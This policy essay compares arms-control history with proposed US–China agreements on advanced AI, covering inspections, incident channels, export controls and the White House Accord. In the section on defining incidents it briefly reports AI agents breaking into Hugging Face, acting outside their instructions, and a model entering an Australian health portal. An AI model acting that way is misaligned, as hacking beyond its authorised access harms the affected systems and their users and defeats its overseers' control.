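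In the second round, the negotiators asked what inspectors needed to know. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had made a banned missile, the SS-20, and still made a permitted one that looked much like it. The Americans designed a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted one. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were mainly trying to hide waste and incompetence. The neutral data centre proposed for AI would likewise be used to answer one agreed question while revealing as little else as possible.

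Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 Washington accused Moscow of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 it left the treaty. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington tends to keep observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The five years between the accusation and the withdrawal support that view, and also suggest that inspections should last as long as the limit does.

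Three treaties on long-range weapons took effect after the INF Treaty. START I, signed in 1991, led to more than 1,000 inspections over 15 years. A short treaty with weaker checks came next, and then New START in 2010, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) reports that each country could make up to 18 inspections a year. On some visits, inspectors picked a missile and counted its warheads, which the host had covered to hide their design. The two sides made 328 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in 2020. Russia's war in Ukraine then kept inspections from resuming.

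New START expired in February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026), Trump declined Putin's offer to observe the treaty's main limits for another year and said he wanted talks that included China.

### Inspecting private companies

AI laboratories are private companies, so the closest precedent for inspecting them may be the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and allows international inspectors into private chemical plants. Governments have destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons under the treaty, and the United States finished destroying its stockpile in 2023.

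The convention also covers ordinary industry, because many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. The treaty lists such chemicals and sets quantities above which a company must declare its production and may have to admit inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague inspects about 240 plants in a normal year. During inspections, hosts can cover equipment and withhold papers that have nothing to do with the treaty. American chemical companies helped to design these rules and supported the treaty, partly because countries that joined would restrict trade with those that did not.

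Routine inspection of private industry is therefore possible on a large scale. Inspecting AI companies would be harder. A chemical company can cover a secret process with a sheet while inspectors take a sample, but an AI developer's most valuable secrets are the code and weights that inspectors need to examine.

Inspectors have had much less success against governments that hide weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators found that it used sarin again in 2017. The convention allows any party to demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country, but nobody has ever carried one out, as Baker and colleagues note. Governments may fear that a wrong accusation would hurt them politically, or that the accused country would demand an inspection of their own sites in return. If an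 AI treaty depended on special inspections, governments might not ask for them either.

### Hotlines and rules at sea

Some agreements reduce danger without limiting any weapon. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The following year the two governments set up a direct teletype line, which carried text because leaders might misunderstand each other on the telephone. They first used it in a crisis during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war. When Israel attacked an American ship by mistake, Washington used the line to tell Moscow why American aircraft were flying towards the area.

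Before the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement, American and Soviet warships often steamed dangerously close to each other and aimed their guns as if about to attack. The agreement forbade simulated attacks, set rules for keeping clear and had the two navies meet every year to review violations. Serious incidents became rarer but did not stop, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The yearly meetings probably helped a great deal, because officers who knew the sea could discuss a specific manoeuvre without involving their leaders. The US–China incident channel for AI could do the same by having engineers from both countries review each case.

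Crisis communication channels and rules for military encounters work only if both sides want to use them. In 2001, after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided, Chinese officials did not answer American calls for hours. In 2023 China's defence minister declined a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The two countries agreed on rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014, but the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023.

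China has barely any nuclear risk-reduction agreements with the United States, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. It has an agreement with Russia to give notice of missile launches, and it voluntarily warned the United States before two long-range missile tests into the Pacific, in 2024 and 2026. The United States and Russia run centres that exchange messages around the clock. On 11 September 2001, the United States used its centre to assure the Kremlin that the American alert was not aimed at Russia.

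### China's own record

China tends to join arms control agreements late, and usually when they require it to give up little. It denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s as a superpower monopoly and joined only in 1992, as one of the five states that the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons. It carried out 45 nuclear tests between 1964 and July 1996, then stopped. Two months later it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which neither China nor the United States has ratified.

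The United States and China disagree about whether China has kept its promise to suspend nuclear testing. NDTV's *US Accuses China Of Conducting 'Secret Nuclear Tests'* reports an American allegation that China carried out a secret test on 22 June 2020 and disguised the explosion. China's ambassador called the accusations unfounded and said that China abides by its commitment, according to Fortune (2026). Muffled explosions of the size alleged are hard to detect from abroad, so neither government can easily prove its case in public.

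Beijing has consistently refused to join American and Russian arms reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. In 2020 its chief arms control official, Fu Cong, said that China would join talks "the next day" if the United States came down to its level, as TRT World's *China challenges US to reduce its nuclear arsenal to same level* reports. Fu's department put the American arsenal at about 20 times China's. UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair* gives estimates for January 2026 of about 620 warheads for China, 5,042 for the United States and 5,420 for Russia. The American arsenal is now about eight times the size of China's, so Beijing's argument is becoming weaker but is still reasonable.

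Trump said in November that China would "catch us within 10 years" (Business Standard, *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy', says Trump*, 2026). That seems unlikely, because China would need more than 40 years to match the American total if it kept adding about 100 warheads a year.

In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". China had already endorsed the same sentence in 2022, with the four other permanent members of the Security Council. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* that Xi also proposed a crisis-communication mechanism. Feng argues in *Donald Trump’s Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China’s Hands* (2026) that Beijing uses the promise of talks, and the threat to end them, to win concessions. A country that intends to keep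 building nuclear weapons gives up little by agreeing to a dialogue.

China does accept inspections under some conditions. It has belonged to the Chemical Weapons Convention from the start, and international inspectors regularly visit its chemical plants. That treaty applies the same rules to everyone, whereas a freeze on nuclear arsenals would lock in China's disadvantage. Beijing would likewise object to freezing each country's computing power, since the United States has about five times as much. A cap on the size of any single training run would be easier to defend as equal treatment.

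### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman argue that states sign so few arms control agreements because the inspections that would deter cheating can also reveal military secrets. Fear of cheating alone doesn't explain it, in their view, because a state could always prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. An agreement therefore needs enough monitoring to deter cheating without making the inspected country vulnerable.

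A simplified version of their model shows how these requirements can conflict. Leaving aside the discount on future gains, a country has no reason to arm in secret when:

**(λ + *τ*(1 − λ)) × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k***

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the other side notices an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the benefit of the deal, which the cheating side loses whether its effort succeeds or is noticed. *G* is the gain from success, and *k* is the cost of trying.

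Suppose that *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 2. If λ is 20%, the other side must detect cheating at least 50% of the time. The required detection rate rises to 73% if λ is 25%, and to 100% if λ is 30%. If any inspections that could catch more than 60% of cheating would also expose the inspected country to attack, an agreement is possible only in the first case. AI could easily resemble the other two, because a secret project might succeed quickly.

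Iraq before the 2003 war is the most troubling example. Saddam Hussein no longer had weapons of mass destruction, but he obstructed inspectors because they wanted to enter his palaces and question the service that guarded him while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Baker and colleagues propose presuming the worst when a government refuses an inspection, which could lead to the same mistake. A treaty would therefore need other ways of settling doubts even more than it would need that presumption.

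Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector could help if both sides trusted it. But the CIA reportedly penetrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq, and Beijing would surely remember this if someone proposed an international AI agency. Better sensors can help by making inspectors unnecessary. Coe and Vaynman credit spy satellites with the success of the 1972 American–Soviet limits on long-range missiles, after similar talks failed in 1964.

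### Which technologies states can limit

Vaynman and Volpe give a different explanation for the same success. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for space flights and nuclear missiles. By the 1970s, it kept its missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets had become larger and still flew from open pads. These differences made the two easy to tell apart, regardless of how good the satellites were.

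The two scholars sorted 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and by how widely armies and the economy use them. The table gives examples.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles | Warships: limits are possible if inspections are restricted or unnecessary |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear fuel plants: limits are possible with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons and modern drones: almost no agreements |

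States let inspectors into nuclear plants because a visit reveals little about their tanks or aircraft. They have been unwilling to allow inspections of satellites, which could expose much more. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to present the same problem as satellites, and suggest regulating what states do with it instead of which systems they possess. This approach supports rules on AI's role in nuclear launch and on how states use autonomous weapons. But it lets other states respond only after a violation, which would be too late for superintelligence or an engineered virus.

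In a 2022 study of AI and arms control for the Center for a New American Security, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth reach similar conclusions by asking whether states want a limit and whether they could make it work. States are more willing to give up a weapon that is horrific or destabilising than one that wins battles. A limit is more likely to work if its boundary is simple, countries can check each other's compliance and only a few countries need to agree. A complete ban on poison gas in war has been easier to maintain than rules about when armies may use it. By this standard, "no launch without a human decision" is a much better rule than "appropriate levels of human judgment".

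*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) adds that no outside authority can force a state to comply, so enforcement usually depends on reciprocity. That works when either side can respond to the other's violation, by resuming what it gave up, before the violation becomes decisive.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A nuclear treaty mainly binds governments, which own the weapons. In AI, private companies build the systems, and governments may know less about them than the companies' engineers do. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that states can inspect companies, but chemical makers did not earn most of their income from the substances the treaty banned. A strict cap on training would restrict an AI laboratory's main business.

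American inspectors who watched a Soviet missile burn knew that it was gone. Inspectors could never know this about a deleted AI model, because software is easy to copy. The arms control limits that worked best covered objects that were slow to build and hard to replace.

AI has far more civilian value than any nuclear weapon. The SS-20 missile had no civilian use, so destroying it cost the Soviet economy nothing. Coe and Vaynman note that the major powers between the world wars could have made air and land forces easier to limit by banning all motor vehicles, but the economic loss would have been enormous. The stricter proposals for AI would also mean giving up economic benefits, though on a smaller scale.

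Diplomacy is slower than AI development. The INF talks took about seven years, including a long break, and the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force four years after countries began signing it. AI can change greatly in less than a year, as the replication tests showed. A treaty that named particular models or skills would probably be out of date before anyone ratified it, so any treaty's technical limits would have to be easy to change.

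The danger of AI is also less obvious than that of nuclear weapons was in 1946, when people already knew what an atomic bomb did to a city. Experts still disagree about whether AI could cause a comparable disaster. Hatz accepts that the two technologies differ greatly but thinks the comparison is still useful, because we can learn from working out why a nuclear method would fail for AI.

### Where it holds

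The comparison with nuclear arms control is strongest for physical inputs. Nuclear inspectors concentrate on enriched uranium and plutonium because a bomb needs one or the other and few plants can produce them. Advanced AI similarly depends on advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. The largest training runs also need buildings that satellites can see. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that on-site inspectors can often make up for verification technology that is not ready yet. Inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, for example, did much of their work by measuring and counting missiles.

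AI inspectors would have a harder job than nuclear inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb and plans its inspections to notice if that much goes missing. That threshold can stay the same because the physics of plutonium does not change. Nobody knows how many chips it would take to build a dangerous AI system, and the number falls as algorithms improve.

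## Political obstacles in Washington and Beijing

Even if inspectors could check compliance with a limit, both governments would have to want it and have officials able to negotiate it. The United States and China first held official talks on AI in 2024 and resumed them only this September. So far they have agreed to keep talking and to warn each other of serious incidents.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

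The first talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* explains that the White House's National Security Council and the State Department's technology envoy led the American side, while the Foreign Ministry department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. According to Carnegie, the Americans at least brought technical experts. Asia Society thinks the talks did not continue under Trump mainly because neither delegation had both the expertise to judge advanced models and authority over them. Trump's dislike of Biden's AI policy probably mattered at least as much.

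The Beijing summit of May 2026 revived the idea. A few days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026). Washington did not immediately publish a matching statement, although Bessent had already talked of a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) argues that Beijing mainly wanted to prolong the trade truce and avoid new tariffs and export controls.

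The AI talks then became part of the trade talks. On 20 September Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York for an eighth round of trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives the AI discussion one sentence. China's Commerce Ministry called the discussion the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent gave more detail, telling CNBC that he wanted protocols on the main risks, including runaway agents and non-state actors, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* in Hong Kong's 信報財經新聞.

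Xi's visit to Washington a few days later produced the only firm results. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House fact sheet announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, which would next meet by November, and a channel for incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel and promised faster work on military crisis communications, but *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports no major breakthrough. The two governments also used different names for the dialogue. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

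Before the summit, the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, proposed five outcomes in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026): an emergency line, a shared definition of a genuine security threat, a regular working group on pacing, open publication of research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the presidents on loss of control. The summit delivered the emergency line and part of the working group proposal, since the new dialogue is regular but has no declared mandate to discuss pacing.

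On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about their differences. China's public summary did not mention either item. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網, gave 27 November as the date of the next session. Before that date, the leaders met in Shenzhen, where they reached an unwritten understanding on military AI and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". The two presidents plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later in December.

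### What counts as an incident

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported in mid-November that the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would qualify or what should follow a warning. The American vocabulary makes it harder to decide which incidents qualify, because if "SI" covers every machine-based system that makes predictions or decisions, a self-driving car crash is an SI incident.

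Both of this summer's accidents would fall under a rule about any loss of control, but neither would fall under one that required harm to the other country. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, both the attacker and the victim were American companies, so Washington could have called it a domestic matter. But Chinese officials would have wanted to know that hundreds of agents had acted outside their instructions, because the next target might be in China. In June, an OpenAI model entered an Australian health portal, but the company found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records.

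Timing is also a problem. Washington would depend on companies such as OpenAI for the facts, so a channel would be useful only if those companies were required to report to the US government within hours.

Christopher LaRoche worries in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one government could still mistake a technical failure for an attack, EconoTimes reports. A low threshold for reporting faults would help, because officials who often exchanged messages about minor ones would know each other before a serious one occurred. But a rival would learn something about a company's weaknesses from each message.

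The two militaries have their own contacts. Their crisis communication working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and naval officers met in Shanghai later that month to review the rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). If an AI system sent a drone into a warship, officials would need to know whether to use the military line or the one that grew out of the trade talks.

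### Guardrails that cost nothing

Trump wants an agreement with China on AI as long as it does not slow American companies down. After Shenzhen he said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". At the press conference where he announced the guardrails, he added that "whoever wins SI wins", according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). A president who believes that the winner takes everything can accept only guardrails that leave the race as it is. A promise to keep people involved in major military operations meets that condition, but a long waiting period or a compute cap does not.

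Bessent's position is slightly more flexible. On 8 September he said the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The Center for American Progress points out that this reasoning might change if China offered to cooperate. But in November Bessent added that American laboratories had to stay at the frontier to defend the country against attacks that use Chinese models. A Chinese offer would not remove this second reason, because criminals would keep the models they had already downloaded even if both countries stopped developing new ones.

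He also told CNBC in September that OpenAI's managers, not a group of agents, were to blame for the Hugging Face attack, and that laboratories could slow down whenever they liked. The administration therefore holds companies responsible for accidents but leaves any slowdown to them, even though no company can easily slow down alone.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, follows the same approach. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

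1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. A committee of independent board members oversees all of this.

The companies also promised to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. This is the closest the Accord comes to a red line, and three of the signatories had recently reported incidents of roughly that kind. But nobody has to publish the audits, and there is no penalty for a breach. Trump called the document "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing. Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

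The Accord allows for later laws, and its third layer could be useful in a deal with China. If Chinese companies accepted outside audits on the same terms, the two governments could compare what the auditors looked for without exchanging models. For now, though, an American negotiator would be asking Beijing to legally require measures that Washington only asks companies to take.

American policy is stricter than the Accord suggests, but much of it is secret. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before release, so that security agencies can test its hacking abilities. The test that decides which models qualify is classified. The Center for American Progress calls the result a "de facto licensing system" and notes that it exempts Chinese open-weight models, which leaves American models more tightly controlled in the United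 States than Chinese ones. The secrecy also complicates diplomacy, because Washington can hardly propose a common threshold for dangerous models if it will not tell China its own.

### Nobody is in charge of the whole subject

In both capitals, most of the people who understand advanced models lack the authority to make decisions about them. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap". The table simplifies Asia Society's survey of the two bureaucracies.

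| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing advanced models | CAISI; Energy Department laboratories for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other research institutes |
| Controlling public release | No agency with general authority | Cyberspace Administration |
| Cyber defence and intelligence | National Security Agency and others | Ministries of State Security and Public Security |
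| Industrial policy | Commerce Department, White House science office | National Development and Reform Commission, industry ministry |
| Military use | Pentagon | People's Liberation Army |
| Leading the AI talks | Treasury | A vice premier responsible for trade and finance |

The Treasury leads the American side because the dialogue grew out of the trade talks and Trump trusts Bessent, but it has few staff who work on AI. CAISI has the most experience of testing models, but it depends on voluntary agreements with companies. In April the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing evaluations.

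The Energy Department is less prominent but may matter more for an agreement. Since April 2024 its laboratories have run classified tests of whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Asia Society suggests starting technical exchanges with chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because neither country wants knowledge of how to make such weapons to spread. Those risks seem a better starting point than cybersecurity, where each government suspects the other of attacking it.

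The head of China's Cyberspace Administration, which runs the registration system for public AI models, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's propaganda department. The best technical work happens in institutes with no power over companies. China's counterpart to CAISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of such institutes and does no testing itself. The Foreign Ministry represents China abroad but cannot give orders to the economic planners, the police or the army.

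Since 2018 the Central Military Commission, which commands China's army, has run groups in cities such as Shenzhen that look for useful commercial technology and pass it to military users. He Lifeng has no authority over these groups. A promise about autonomous weapons would therefore need the agreement of generals who are not at the talks and have strong reasons to hide what they are building. The Pentagon would be just as reluctant to open its programmes, although Congress and federal auditors publish some information about them.

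These gaps also make ordinary requests look suspicious. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot assess a model's safety without access to it, but many people in Washington see this argument as an attempt to obtain American technology. Close cooperation between American laboratories and security agencies looks to Beijing like preparation for conflict.

Institutional fragmentation makes detailed technical rules harder to agree on, but it only partly explains the lack of progress. China's system can move quickly when Xi decides something matters, and Washington took only days to restrict Anthropic's models in June. Neither Xi nor the US president has yet given one institution the job of negotiating limits, probably because neither wants them strongly enough.

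### Congress and the two-thirds rule

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and some of them want much more than guardrails. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari wrote that Congress must pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027, according to VOA. Such views do not commit the party, and Trump can veto any bill. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

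A treaty would face a similar barrier in the Senate. The Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote, and neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s. The Senate rejected the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. In 1997 it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 to 26, after the chemical industry had supported it. An AI treaty would probably need support from at least some of the big AI companies.

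A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement or a political commitment, but the next president can abandon it just as easily. Barack Obama never sent the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to the Senate as a treaty, and Donald Trump left it in 2018. Alternatively, both houses of Congress can approve an agreement by simple majority, as they did in 1972 with the first American–Soviet limits on long-range missiles. Federal law requires either a treaty or an act of Congress for agreements that limit American armaments in a militarily significant way, which could include a ban on some autonomous weapons. Limits on private laboratories would also need legislation, because signing an international agreement does not give anyone the power to inspect companies such as OpenAI.

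Xi has no comparable problem at home, because the standing committee of China's legislature, which ratifies treaties, does what the party leadership wants. The difference weakens the American side in a negotiation, because Beijing has to consider whether Trump's successor will keep what Trump promises in return for a concession.

### Beijing's conditions

Shortly before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV published a commentary that many analysts read as setting two Chinese conditions: the talks should separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and any rules should apply just as effectively to American companies. According to the commentary, Washington should investigate companies such as Anthropic, publish how they identify users and subject them to outside audits before asking China to restrict its models.

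The United States is further from meeting the second condition than the Center for American Progress thinks. The center believes the country already meets most of it, because state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require independent audits from January 2028. But state investigations do not bind the federal government, the audits are more than a year away, and the federal framework is secret. Still, Washington could meet the condition without much difficulty, and doing so would also benefit Americans.

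The first condition is harder to meet because many capabilities are both a threat and a competitive advantage. A model that can find flaws in banking software is dangerous in a criminal's hands but also valuable to the company that sells it. If the United States had to prove that a proposed limit had no effect on competition, it could propose almost no limits. A more workable test would be whether the limit applied equally to both countries and whether the United States would still want it if China were ahead.

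Suspicion of American motives also affects domestic politics in China. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted the September talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries in July. If people believe the United States is asking for restraint out of weakness, a Chinese official who agrees to slow down will look foolish. The government's angry reaction to Amodei's September essay is consistent with this suspicion.

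Beijing nevertheless has a strong reason to care about loss of control. The Center for American Progress argues that an AI system that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. The think tank suspects that Chinese leaders feel confident about their own companies and worry more about an American laboratory rushing a release. If so, they would favor limits on American companies and consider limits on Chinese ones unnecessary, which is almost the reverse of the view in Washington.

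### Chip controls and model controls

Export controls have shaped the talks more than anything else. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The best chip that Chinese companies may now buy, under licence, is Nvidia's H200. The Straits Times reported that on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department also restricted Chinese companies' access to chips in other countries, where they had been renting computing power. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains that advanced chips now need a licence if they are in a data centre that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies.

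The rule seems to have had an effect. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* cites reports that the rule has slowed work on some Chinese models. It also reports that Alibaba is training its next flagship model on its own chips and that DeepSeek is using Huawei's. Bessent says that China has ordered few H200s and is probably many years behind in making chips. China's lag should give the United States leverage, because China would badly want better chips, but its few orders suggest that it has decided to manage without them.

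The export controls both help and hinder a future agreement. They keep the American lead large enough to make a pause less risky, and they require data-centre owners to identify their customers, as a compute cap would. But they also push Chinese companies towards chips that no American firm makes or tracks, so inspectors would need far more help from Beijing to count them. The controls deepen China's distrust as well, and on 4 December Guo complained of a "technological iron curtain".

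In October, China published a draft of its own export controls, which would restrict 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported. These include tools trained on sensitive data and tools that can be used for hacking. The draft does not cover technology that is already public, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports.

This draft could be used to protect Chinese secrets or to put pressure on foreign customers. It could also give Beijing the legal means to enforce a red line on dangerous releases. If a company needed a licence to publish the weights of a new model, officials could first require a test for hacking ability. It is unclear whether they would refuse a licence to a national champion, and the simplified procedure suggests that they do not intend to refuse licences often. Even so, they would be able to assess the risk before anyone could download the model.

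### Should Washington trade chips for restraint?

Supporters of trading chips for limits on AI argue that chips are among the few things the United States has that Beijing wants. Under most proposed limits, China would give up progress in return for a promise that the United States will do the same, and Beijing doubts such promises. Chips would benefit China immediately and give it something to lose, since Washington could stop deliveries after a breach. If Chinese chips keep improving, the offer will be worth less every year, which is a reason to make it soon.

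The main objection to the exchange is that China could break its promise the day after the chips arrived and keep using them for years. Delivering the chips in instalments would reduce this risk, but the leverage over China would end with the last delivery. It would be better to trade rented computing power, because an American or allied data centre could cut off a Chinese customer at once and would have records of roughly how much computing the customer had used. The November rule restricts this kind of access, so Washington could offer to relax it for companies that accepted agreed limits. Beijing might refuse because its companies would depend on American goodwill and would have to run valuable models on machines that Americans could monitor.

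There is also a good case for keeping the safety talks separate from trade and chip controls. Sheehan argues that safety work done as a grudging concession tends to fail, and a government that expects concessions in return for safety measures has a reason to delay those it would have taken anyway. Linking the subjects also exposes the safety talks to disputes over tariffs. When Bessent and He discussed the incident channel in September, the trade truce was due to expire on 10 November, and its collapse could have ended the AI talks before their second session. In the United States, a president who eased chip controls in return for Chinese promises would be accused of trading away national security, and Congress could write the controls into law.

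Whether to link an agreement to chip export controls depends on what the two sides want to limit. Warnings about accidents and tests for biological risks benefit both countries without further concessions, so tying these measures to chips would only put them at risk. But a cap on compute restricts what each side may do with its chips, and China is unlikely to accept one while the United States separately decides how many chips China may have. Any serious negotiation over a cap would therefore also become a negotiation over export controls.

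### Britain, the UN and rival clubs

China says the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. Guo took this position in September when asked whether talks with Washington were enough, and described the bilateral dialogue as a useful addition, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In a joint statement with the Netherlands, China also supported multilateral rules on military AI and a role for the UN, according to the Egyptian site elbalad.news' *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. Beijing risks little by supporting binding rules at the UN, because Trump opposes any form of "globalist regulation" and Washington is sure to resist such rules there.

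China has also promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Xi proposed it to Asian and Pacific leaders in 2025 and spoke at its launch this year, where he called for openness and for AI to stay under human control. The United States has a rival group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure the AI supply chain among its partners. Each group may agree on standards for its members, but the United States and China cannot negotiate with each other in either one.

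The United States and China both belong to the G20, and Britain takes over its presidency from the United States at the Miami summit. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree on an AI "compact" when they meet in Manchester in November 2027. According to a Politico analysis reported by the Greek site enikos.gr, he has proposed four principles: human control of AI, openness about what laboratories discover, independent checks on how developers manage risks, and making the most of AI's benefits.

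The third principle is the most promising, because it resembles both the outside auditing in the White House Accord and the audits demanded in the CCTV commentary. Britain's AISI has also tested advanced models more openly than either superpower has. Some officials envisage technical standards first, which companies could largely police themselves, and then a formal global agreement. They expect the United States, China or both to resist the agreement.

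Burnham's plan has obvious weaknesses. One Labour MP told Politico that Washington and Beijing have no idea what Britain wants from the G20. Burnham's team finished the four principles the weekend before he presented them to Parliament. He told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards, but his own summit takes place that month. The plan is modelled on Gordon Brown's G20 presidency after the 2008 financial crisis, but governments acted then because banks were already failing.

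The UN's dialogue, which resumes in May, cannot bind anyone. British officials will raise the four principles privately in Miami, where the programme has no separate session on technology. Jonathan Black, a former British G20 negotiator, expects the outline of any Manchester agreement to emerge at preparatory meetings this winter and in March.
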